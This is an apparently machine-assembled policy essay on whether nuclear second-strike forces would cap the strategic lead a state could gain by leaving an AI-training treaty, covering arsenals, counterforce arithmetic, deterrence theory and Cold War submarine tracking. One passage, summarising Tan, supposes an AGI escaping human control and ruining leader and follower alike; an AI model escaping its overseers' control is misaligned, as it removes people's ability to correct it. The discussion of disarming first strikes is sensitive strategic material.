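# Nuclear deterrence as a limit on an AI lead gained by leaving a treaty

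## Second-strike forces and the lead a state could gain by leaving an AI treaty

Nuclear deterrence means restraining a rival by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if a state could still retaliate after being attacked, so nuclear-armed states spend heavily on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive such an attack. These forces have made it hard for even much richer and better-armed states to impose their will on a nuclear rival. Advanced AI might change that, and the possibility would matter a great deal if a state left a treaty limiting AI.

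Suppose the United States, China and their allies sign an agreement that caps the training of AI systems. Some years later one of them leaves, either by withdrawing lawfully or by openly abandoning the terms, and restarts the training runs that the agreement had forbidden. It soon has a lead of several months, where "lead" means the calendar time a rival would need to reach the leader's present AI capability. Its rivals still have their nuclear weapons. The state that left has a decisive strategic advantage only if its lead is large enough for it to impose its will on all its rivals, including the nuclear-armed ones. No such agreement exists, so every conclusion about leaving one is conditional.

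Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, even very large economic and military gains from AI will not necessarily let one major power dominate another. They argued that such gains could allow this if AI undermines deterrence.

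### How retaliation survives an attack

The simplest way to protect a missile is to put it in a silo, a hardened shaft in the ground. But silos do not move, and an attacker can learn where they are. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, points out that one missile carrying several independently aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos. The main remedy is launch on warning, in which a state retaliates when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This is partly why Russia and the United States keep warheads on high alert, and they hold nearly all of the world's 2,100 to 2,200 such warheads. China appears to be building the same option. According to the US Defense Department, cited in the chapter, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile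 within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Ground radars would then probably confirm the attack.

Other weapons survive by being hard to find. A ballistic-missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and can stay submerged for months, hidden by water that blocks radar almost completely. A mobile launcher, usually a very large truck, carries and fires a nuclear missile and survives by moving and hiding. Russia and China have mobile launchers, but Winter-Levy says the United States does not because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on its highways. Bombers are the most exposed when on the ground, so they have to take off or disperse before an attack arrives.

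Second-strike forces depend on nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, command posts and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit the order. A submarine that survives an attack but receives no order cannot retaliate unless its crew has authority to act alone.

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Outsiders now have less to check them against because New START, under which the United States and Russia declared their strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

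| | United States | Russia | China | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 225 | 290 |
| Of these, deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 | 120 | 280 |
| Silo launchers (intercontinental) | 400 | 52, plus a share of 272 that are either silo or mobile | about 343 | none | none |
| Mobile launchers | none | the rest of the 272 | 132 intercontinental; 300 intermediate-range, about a third with a nuclear role | none | none |
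| Ballistic-missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Submarines at sea in peacetime | at most 10–11 | at most about 11 | about 1, near-continuously | 1 at all times | at most 3 |
| Aircraft with a strategic nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 | none | 50 |

In the tables behind these figures, only the British entry counts boats at sea. The American, Russian and French entries are upper limits, calculated by subtracting boats in overhaul or maintenance from the fleet. The Chinese entry is based on reports of near-continuous patrols.

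What an attacker would have to find differs greatly by country. Britain's whole force at sea is one submarine with about 40 warheads. Russia might have several submarines at sea, along with a large fleet of missile trucks. An American submarine carries 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, so an attacker who missed one submarine would miss 80 to 100 warheads.

China is a harder case because it has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States but keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. A surprise attack during a calm period would face a far smaller second-strike force than an attack after weeks of tension, once China had moved warheads to their launchers. Another state's exit from an AI treaty might well prompt China to move them.

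### Three ways to defeat retaliation

Lalwani lists three ways to undermine a rival's second strike: destroying the weapons, blocking the order to fire them, and intercepting the missiles in flight.

An attack that destroys all of a state's second-strike forces is a disarming first strike, which strategists also call a "splendid first strike." It is the extreme form of counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's weapons and command systems instead of its cities. The attacker must locate every submarine and mobile launcher at roughly the same time and hit the silos before their missiles launch.

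Blocking the order means disabling nuclear command and control, by cyber attack or by other means, so that surviving weapons stay where they are.

Missile defense relies on interceptors, which are missiles based on the ground or in orbit and built to destroy incoming missiles or warheads. Because the rival can respond by adding missiles, analysts look at the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount the defender must spend to offset each dollar the rival spends on weapons.

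A state can combine a strike on a rival's warheads, disruption of its command network, and missile interceptors, and the combination is more worrying than any of them alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival has 600 warheads ready to fire. A strike that destroys 90 percent of them leaves 60. If disruption of the command network prevents half of those from launching, 30 are launched. If interceptors stop half of the 30, 15 get through. Together the three measures stop 97.5 percent of the arsenal, even though none of them is close to perfect.

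Actual submarine losses would be less smooth than the percentages imply. An attacker either finds a submarine or misses it, and one missed submarine could add dozens of warheads back to the total. The measures could also undermine each other. Interference with a command network, for example, might warn the defending state of an attack and prompt it to launch its silo missiles.

Fifteen warheads would still be a catastrophe for the country they hit. A policy of reducing the harm from retaliation without eliminating it is called damage limitation. Strategists disagree about how much damage a government would accept to win.

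### What the draft treaties say about leaving

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the calculations used to train a model) and move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities.

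Article XV of the draft lets a party leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The Outer Space Treaty requires the same notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. More unusually, the departing party must use those months to hand over its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or render them permanently inoperable, under supervision. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes this as a process for "orderly withdrawal." A state that complied would have almost nothing left to build a lead with, so under this draft only a state that broke the exit terms or hid some of its hardware could gain one.

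For that case the draft relies on force. A state that leaves remains subject to the "protective actions" of Article XII, which include sabotage by cyber operations, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. Nuclear weapons first become relevant to the exit problem here, and they favor the state that leaves. Scher and colleagues cite Iraq and Iran as precedents for armed action, but neither had nuclear weapons. For North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, they cite sanctions as the precedent and concede that sanctions did not stop it. If the United States or China left, the forces in the table would protect its data centers as well as its cities.

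Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a much shorter notice period of four months, for a different purpose. It is meant to free signatories in time to stay ahead of an outsider that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts to build. Finke bases the figure on construction times. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements, so it is short but not unusual. Finke also assumes that signatories cannot switch off one another's chips by technical means and that the main harm to a violator is to its reputation.

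The two proposals conflict. A long notice period gives the remaining parties time to verify that the leaver has disarmed, while a short one lets all the parties leave quickly if someone outside the treaty advances rapidly.

### How large the gap is now

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the same average lead since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

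Newer estimates fall on both sides of seven months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to be four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

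In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the leading American models in one set of front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models were six to eight months behind American ones. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported his view in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

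That is probably too strong a claim about AI capability in general. The Decoder reported, based on a CAISI time series, that Chinese models still consistently trail the American trend in cyber capability, with K3 included. This comparison is uncertain because CAISI estimated K3's cyber skill from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure the lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes the options. Dating a Chinese model by the nearest weaker American model overstates the lag, while dating it by the nearest stronger one understates it. Fitting trend lines to both countries' models avoids that bias but smooths out sudden jumps, and K3 may be one.

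A lead of four to eight months seems a fair estimate for mid-2026, though the short end is uncertain. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, so a state that kept its best systems secret could be further ahead than the published figures show.

### Notice, lead and fielded weapons

The lead after an exit could differ from today's gap, which years under a common training cap might shrink or preserve. If both sides advance at the same speed once they are free to train, the leaver's lead is roughly the gap on the day it resumes plus its head start, meaning the time it trains before its rivals resume. If the United States left with a seven-month lead and got a four-month head start, it would be 11 months ahead. China, starting seven months behind, would need a seven-month head start to draw level. This estimate fails if AI begins to speed up AI research, because a lead could then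 keep growing after the rivals had resumed.

Advance notice reduces the head start a state can gain by withdrawing. If a state announces its withdrawal 12 months ahead, everyone else has 12 months to prepare, and its rivals would still have chips in their monitored facilities. To gain a large head start, a state would have to cheat before announcing its withdrawal, or never announce it.

A state also needs time to turn better AI into a working weapon, which neither the notice nor the lead measures. Ordinary strategic programs are slow. Kristensen and Korda report that the first patrol of America's new Columbia-class submarine has slipped to 2031 at the earliest, and that Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. Britain began building its Dreadnought submarines in 2016 and will not have one in service until the early 2030s. A crash program with AI doing much of the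 design might go far faster than these peacetime projects, but factories would still have to build the ocean sensors and interceptors. A cyber attack on a command network needs much less hardware, so a lead of a few months could matter soonest for blocking the order to retaliate.

Rivals would be adapting in the meantime. Strategists call the period after new threats to an arsenal have arrived, but before its owner has adapted, a window of vulnerability. Gan has modeled how long a lead must last to be decisive, which depends on whether the state that left the treaty can open such a window and act before it closes.

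## Theory: what the threat of retaliation can and cannot prevent

A state that leaves the treaty and pulls ahead might never open such a window, but it would still be richer and better armed than its rivals. Nuclear strategists have long asked how much these advantages help against a state that can retaliate.

### Resolve and the ceiling on coercion

The classic theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis. As Winter-Levy summarized it for 80,000 Hours, once both sides have nuclear weapons, a dispute tends to go to the side with more resolve, meaning the one that cares more about the outcome and will run a greater risk of nuclear war to get it. Relative wealth and firepower matter much less.

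Carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate is suicidal, so the threat is hard to believe. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war instead. A state can mobilize troops, put its forces on alert or fight a small battle, and each step raises the chance that both sides lose control of events. Gavin, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes a 1961 memo on the Berlin crisis in which Schelling advised President Kennedy that the purpose of any nuclear use would be to raise the risk facing the Soviet leadership, and that destroying the target would be incidental.

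An example with invented numbers shows how the poorer state can win. Suppose each side would lose 100 points in a nuclear war. The poorer state is defending its own territory and would lose 20 points by giving in, so it will accept up to a 20 percent chance of war. The leader cares less about the territory and would lose only 5 points by backing down, so it will accept only a 5 percent chance. If both sides keep raising the risk, the leader stops first. This would still be true if its economy were ten times larger, because a larger economy changes none of these numbers.

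This limits how far a leading state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival. It can press the rival on minor matters, but as its demands approach the rival's territory or the survival of the rival's government, the rival will run more risk than the leading state will. Jervis concluded in 1989 that political outcomes between such states should have little to do with the nuclear or the conventional balance. Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, went further and held that nuclear weapons "negate the advantages of conventional superiority," according to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*.

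Winter-Levy's test cases are Russia and North Korea. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Yet Washington has had little success making either government give way on issues it cares about.

North Korea looks like the stronger example, but it was already hard to coerce before it had nuclear weapons, because its artillery could shell Seoul and China backed it. Winter-Levy himself points out that the United States failed to impose its will on Vietnam and the Taliban, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons do seem to add protection against the worst outcome, being overthrown by invasion. The United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq this way, and nobody has tried that against a nuclear-armed state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise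 concludes that no one can force Russia, North Korea, Pakistan or Israel to give up their nuclear weapons.

The Russian case suggests that a nuclear-armed state may tolerate a more serious attack than it claims before using nuclear weapons. Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, recounts that Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers with drones anyway, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The raid did not come close to disarming Russia, because it left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched. But a state with an AI lead might conclude that it could also attack a rival's nuclear forces a little at a time without provoking nuclear retaliation.

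In both cases the stronger side had more money and better conventional arms but could not find and destroy the rival's whole arsenal. These cases therefore support the idea of a limit on an AI lead only where the weaker side could still retaliate after an attack.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI could remove the limit that nuclear deterrence places on an AI lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to speed up every kind of military research.

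They describe two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrents still worked. It might have a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that knock out electronics, or a new generation of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat nuclear retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy. It might have sensors that reveal submarines, AI that locates every mobile launcher, or a missile shield that eliminates a rival's ability to strike back.

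The distinction is useful, but it sorts weapons by what they destroy, whereas deterrence depends on how the victim responds. A cyberattack that shut down all of China's electricity and water would count as subnuclear because it would leave China's missiles intact, but it would threaten the survival of the Chinese state about as directly as an invasion would. Preble and Ruiz (2026) note in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* that some strategists already favor threatening nuclear use in reply to non-nuclear attacks. Some non-nuclear weapons also threaten the nuclear arsenal itself. Galileo argues in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* that long-range conventional weapons aimed at nuclear forces are already eroding confidence that those forces would survive.

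### What a leader could take

The threat of retaliation is probably least able to prevent economic gains. A leader that uses AI to double its output, win export markets and draw away its rivals' trading partners has attacked nobody, and its rivals never reach a point where they must either give way or raise the risk of war. Sanctions are more openly hostile, but Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that their record against nuclear-armed states is "extremely mixed, to put it very generously." He says the same of cyber and information operations.

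Conventional military gains are least likely to provoke nuclear retaliation when they are far from the rival's homeland. Preble and Ruiz, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, distinguish simple deterrence, which protects a state's own homeland from nuclear attack, from extended deterrence, which protects its allies. Few people doubt that a state would retaliate against an attempt to destroy it, but it is much less clear that the United States would sacrifice Boston to defend Berlin. Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank that wants fewer American military commitments, argues that promises to defend an ally lose credibility when the ally's fate is not vital to the state making them.

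Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define, following OpenAI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They observe that nuclear powers generally neither use nuclear weapons in proxy wars nor threaten to, so the side with the stronger conventional forces can expect to win. This counts against Waltz's view. A state that alone had AGI could start such wars with little fear of a nuclear reply. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the race, it would lose "the power to police the globe" but could still defend its own territory. For example, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

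Their rule is hardest to apply where the two sides disagree about what counts as home territory. China regards Taiwan as its own, so if the United States had the AI lead, it could not assume that a war over Taiwan would stay below China's nuclear threshold just because the fighting was outside the mainland.

The threat of nuclear retaliation limits some uses of a cyber advantage more than others. States already spy on one another's networks, and sometimes sabotage them, without provoking a nuclear response. The danger is much greater near nuclear command and control systems, where Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack could set off an escalatory spiral.

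Deterrence also fails against covert gains, because a state can retaliate only for acts it notices and can trace. A leader could use AI to find most of its rivals' missile trucks by analyzing satellite images and intercepted signals that it already collects. Winter-Levy says the rivals might not know that anything had changed.

All these gains together would probably not amount to a decisive strategic advantage while retaliation remained possible. A rival that has lost its markets, allies and overseas influence but can still destroy the leader's cities is in roughly North Korea's position, poor and isolated but still governing itself. The rival might also resist before it loses that much, because a leader that keeps making small gains will eventually threaten something the rival would rather risk war than lose. In a 1963 speech that Preble and Ruiz quote, Kennedy warned against confrontations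 that leave a nuclear power to choose between humiliating retreat and nuclear war.

Lesser gains could still become decisive in two ways. The leader could spend its new wealth on ocean sensors and interceptors until it had a strategic monopoly, or the rival's government could fall from within. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 despite having thousands of nuclear warheads. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describing an "eternal 1991" that superiority in AI might bring about. But the hardware would be slow to build and Soviet decline took decades, so the 11-month lead in the earlier example of an American exit would have to grow a great deal before either mattered.

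### Why a decisive lead has to defeat retaliation

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman do not make that claim themselves, but they identify two conditions that would have to hold for it to be true. The jump in military capability would have to be extremely fast, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. The jump would also have to undermine nuclear retaliation.

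They use the example of a war between the United States and China to explain the need to defeat retaliation. The United States might win, but it will not start one because it could lose a major American city. Better drones or a stronger economy might make the victory more complete, but the city would be just as exposed.

This is partly a matter of definition, since an advantage that leaves a rival able to retaliate is not decisive in the sense used here. A state that leaves a treaty in order to race would gain less than advocates of racing suppose if AI cannot defeat retaliation. If AI can defeat it, rivals have reason to see the project as a threat to their existence and to attack it before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on which is more likely. They assume a decisive advantage for the sake of argument and show that racing for it would be dangerous.

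Goldstein and Salib are also unsure whether AGI could disable an arsenal, but they describe how threatened states would respond. None of the measures they describe requires AI as good as the leader's. A government that feared its president would be assassinated could authorize more people to launch. It could build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps canceling the launch. It could also threaten to detonate a stockpile hidden in a remote place, risking nuclear winter, a severe disruption of the climate. Missile defense could not prevent this because the bombs would be detonated on the ground.

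The stockpile threat is hard to believe, because the state making it would suffer along with everyone else. Delegation and automation are more realistic. Russia has reportedly kept a Soviet-era system, Perimeter, that passes launch authority downward if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Such systems make retaliation more certain, but they make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. An exit could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if the leading state never came close to being able to disarm its rivals.

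### The all-or-nothing calculation

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming first strike might tempt a leader because it could start and end a great-power war within hours, leaving the loser at the attacker's mercy. But the strike has to destroy all of the rival's weapons. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. On average two weapons would survive, and the chance that three or more survive is about one in three. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one.

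Real failures would be correlated. Suppose the 200 weapons are missiles on ten submarines, 20 on each. The attacker then has ten targets instead of 200. If it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine, it destroys the whole force about 90 percent of the time, but when it fails, at least 20 missiles survive.

A single flaw in the attacker's system could affect every target at once. Suppose an AI system tracks missile trucks almost perfectly, but there is a 5 percent chance that the rival has a new decoy that fools it. The attacker's chance of destroying each of 200 trucks is 99.95 percent if there is no decoy and 81 percent if there is one. The average is 99 percent, but the chance of destroying all 200 is 86 percent, compared with 13 percent if each truck independently had a 99 percent chance of being destroyed. If the decoy exists, about 38 trucks survive.

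So if one very good system can find everything, the 13 percent figure overstates the difficulty of a disarming strike. But the attacker cannot find out beforehand whether the decoy exists. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could be certain of the location of every enemy weapon only if it were also certain that it had seen through every countermeasure, which it could not test in advance. The Modern War Institute also expects any lead in the contest between hiding and finding to be hard to assess at the time, which could make leaders less willing to strike first.

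### When a first strike would pay

How sure an attacker needs to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for this. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, I its fixed cost, D the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and p the probability that it succeeds. The expected payoff from attacking is pV − (1 − p)D − I. Waiting preserves the status quo, which counts as zero. The two options are equally good when

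V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

and a state that cares only about average payoffs attacks if the prize is worth more than this. The table shows the result for I = 1 and D = 100. Its first row uses the 200 independent weapons from the previous example.

| Probability of success (p) | Prize needed to justify an attack (V) |
|---|---|
| 0.134 | 654 |
| 0.5 | 102 |
| 0.95 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 |

An attack with a 50 percent chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth more than everything the attacker could lose, but a prize worth a fiftieth of that loss is enough when the chance is 99 percent. By this arithmetic, AI could make a first strike tempting well before it made success certain. Leaders are probably more cautious than the formula implies. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when the Soviets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

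The formula's main weakness is that it sets D, the damage from any failure, at 100, whether one warhead gets through or all 200 do. Suppose instead that each warhead that lands does half a point of damage, and that the attacker still gets its prize if a few land. With the 200 independent weapons, two survive on average, so the expected damage is 1. The prize needed to justify the same attack then falls from 654 to 2.

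The truth is probably somewhere in between. The first few warheads would hit the largest cities and so do a disproportionate share of the damage, and a country that had lost its capital might be unable to collect its prize. Still, the result varies from 2 to 654 depending on how one judges the effect of the first few warheads.

It is also doubtful that waiting has a value of zero. A state loses something by waiting if its lead will expire in a few months or if it expects its rival to attack. If that loss is 5, the prize needed at p = 0.95 drops from 6.3 to about 1. A brief window of vulnerability can therefore be more dangerous than a lasting advantage.

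Tan writes mainly about the race to AGI and uses the nuclear formula as a contrast. He argues that an AGI that escaped control would ruin the leader and the follower alike. Since a state would be ruined whether it led or followed, the prospect of ruin deters nobody. He calls the result the "suicide region," in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

Tan argues that an AGI leader faces "no credible threat of a second strike," because a leader that kept control of its AGI would dominate the loser in every domain. Whether AGI would bring such dominance over a nuclear-armed state is disputed. Tan assumes that the loser's share of the prize is close to zero, but does not show how AGI would find submarines or stop missiles.

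If the follower's arsenal survived, the follower could retaliate if the leader used AGI against it, and that prospect would still affect the leader's decision. Tan finds that a large enough private liability on whoever deploys AGI would eliminate the suicide region. A surviving nuclear force could work similarly, but only against uses of AGI that the follower would risk nuclear war to stop.

### Assured retaliation against damage limitation

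Strategists have argued about the size of D for decades. The dominant school among academics holds that a state needs enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage, and that relative numbers hardly matter beyond that. Winter-Levy explains that even if AI let the United States destroy 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, the other 10 percent would still be devastating. Preble and Ruiz defend this position, which they call sufficiency. They add that going beyond sufficiency makes a state less safe, because its rivals see the buildup as preparation for an attack and respond with countermeasures.

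Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The US government has long sided with them. Preble and Ruiz call Matthew Kroenig's *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) perhaps the most explicit recent case for nuclear superiority.

The best argument for damage limitation is that it can be useful without a war. In the earlier crisis example, each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and the leader would accept a 5 percent risk of war while the rival would accept 20 percent. If AI-guided strikes and missile defenses cut the leader's loss from 100 to 20, the leader would accept a 25 percent risk, and the rival would back down first. The leader could then coerce the rival beyond the earlier limit, even though it could not prevent retaliation.

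The reduction would have to be very large, however. If the leader's loss fell only from 100 to 80, the leader would accept a risk of about 6 percent, and the rival would still outlast it. Powell (2003) reached a similar conclusion about American missile defense against a small nuclear state. The defenses would make that state more likely to back down in a crisis, but only modestly unless they were very good. They would also probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States unless they were extremely effective.

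The best reply from the assured-retaliation side is that the rival will adapt. If the leader gets better at finding missile trucks, the rival can build more of them, disperse them or adopt launch on warning, and the leader's expected loss rises again. The leader also cannot know in advance whether it would lose two cities or 20. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued in 2006 that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, conceded that a rival afraid of a first strike might act rashly and cause the war that primacy was supposed to prevent. Preble and Ruiz claim that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe.

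Governments' peacetime purchases suggest otherwise. Nina Tannenwald, a scholar of nuclear restraint who contributed to Gavin's roundtable, cites Reagan's pursuit of missile defense and George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as attempts to escape a vulnerability that states should accept under Jervis's theory. Jervis thought officials were applying ideas from conventional war to weapons that had made those ideas obsolete. Another possibility is that leaders want protection in case deterrence fails but do not trust that protection enough to risk relying on it.

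That distinction matters for a state with an AI lead. Damage limitation is most persuasive when war seems likely anyway, because the state then saves 18 cities it would otherwise lose. A leading state considering a war to dominate its rivals could keep all its cities by doing nothing, so it would want to be nearly certain that none of their weapons would survive. In an unplanned crisis, over Taiwan or an attack on a data center, it might accept more risk even with much weaker protection.

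## The historical record: earlier leads over nuclear rivals

The United States has held large military leads before, and how it used them is the best available guide to how a government might treat an AI lead. Three were over the Soviet Union. A fourth was over Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons but did have mobile missile launchers that American aircraft spent six weeks trying to destroy.

### The atomic monopoly and the 1950s

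From the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not have many, and published counts differ. The table compares Gartner's series in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard reference work on American statistics, with rougher mid-year figures from the website Weapons and Warfare.

| American nuclear weapons | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
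|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 32 | 110 | 235 | 369 |
| Weapons and Warfare (mid-year) | about 7 | about 25 | about 50 | at least 300 |

In both series, the arsenal is small for most of the monopoly and grows quickly only around its end. The bombs were also awkward to use. According to Weapons and Warfare, those in stock around 1950 were more than ten feet long and weighed over five tons. The military normally kept them in pieces, and a trained crew needed almost a day to assemble one.

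Few Americans knew how many nuclear weapons their country had in 1949. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a speech that year by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control. He complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500.

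The American nuclear monopoly gave Washington little power over Moscow. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the United States responded with an airlift. These events fit the theory that resolve matters more than firepower, but the American arsenal may also have been too small to give Washington much leverage.

Advocates of preventive war argued that the American advantage would expire. Once the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, they said, the United States would be vulnerable forever, so it should fight while it could still win. In the terms of Tan's formula, waiting had a high cost. They kept making this argument after the American monopoly ended in 1949, because the Soviets had only a few bombs for some years. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a public speech that the United States start a war to compel peace,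 and the Truman administration disowned the speech.

In NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, the administration had already considered a surprise attack on the Soviet Union and rejected it for practical, moral and political reasons. The paper estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans.

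Winter-Levy emphasizes the second reason. He told 80,000 Hours that American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. He takes this as evidence that norms can stop a state from using all its power.

That is probably right, but for most of the monopoly we cannot tell from the evidence whether the United States chose restraint or simply lacked the means. With a few dozen unassembled bombs, it could not have forced the Soviet Union to surrender even if it had wanted to. The early 1950s are a better test. Gartner counts 549 warheads that American bombers could deliver in 1951, when the Soviets had few bombs and poor means of getting them to the United States. Washington still did not attack. But the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in reply, so American leaders were never held back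 by conscience alone, and never had to decide whether to attack a rival great power that could not hit back at all.

The American advantage continued through much of the 1950s. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* calls part of that decade a brief window of nuclear primacy, when the United States might have been able to disarm the Soviet Union. The window closed as the Soviets built long-range missiles and then submarines that could survive an attack, which took until well into the 1960s. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. By then the extra warheads no longer gave the United States a way to attack without facing retaliation.

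The Soviet Union needed four years to end the American nuclear monopoly and more than another decade to build a dependable second-strike force. It was very vulnerable for much of that time and survived partly because the United States chose not to attack.

### Tracking Soviet submarines

Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that Soviet submarines could often be found, although they were supposed to guarantee retaliation because nobody could find them. They argue that the United States developed substantial abilities to track both submarines and mobile missiles, during and after the Cold War, and that most analysts have underrated how vulnerable second-strike forces were.

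American success depended partly on geography. To reach the open Atlantic, Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters, most famously the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines could sail straight into the deep ocean from either coast. Soviet boats were also noisier than American ones, so a listener at a chokepoint had a good chance of hearing them.

The United States used several listening systems at once. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, lists those that Long and Green describe. They include the Sound Surveillance System (a network of microphones on the seabed) and a later system in which ships towed long strings of microphones. The Navy and the National Security Agency also intercepted Soviet signals.

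The advantage lasted from roughly the 1960s to the 1980s. Winter-Levy, who draws on Long and Green's research, told 80,000 Hours that the Soviets were slow to change how they used their submarines and to make them quieter. Over around two decades, they built quieter submarines and armed them with longer-range missiles. The longer range let the submarines stay near the Soviet coast, where the rest of the navy could protect them, instead of passing Iceland, where they could be heard.

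Accounts differ on how close the United States came to a disarming capability. Pimpale writes that it could detect and track almost all Soviet ballistic-missile submarines. Winter-Levy says that the Navy was better at tracking them than people commonly acknowledge, but never good enough for a disarming first strike. Long and Green mainly claim that American intelligence was far better than most knowledgeable experts believed, and they warn readers not to confuse this with stronger claims they do not make. Ross admires their article but expects skeptics to object that it describes these capabilities with words such as "likely," "could have" and "suggestive."

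The cautious version seems better supported. Following most submarines most of the time is a remarkable achievement, but it is not enough for a disarming strike.

The attacker would also have had to destroy the silos. Pimpale reports that a secret government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new and very accurate MX missile might allow the United States to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. With that many silos, even a 99 percent chance of destroying each one would leave about 14 intact on average, and many Soviet missiles carried several warheads. The Soviets could also have launched their missiles on warning of an attack.

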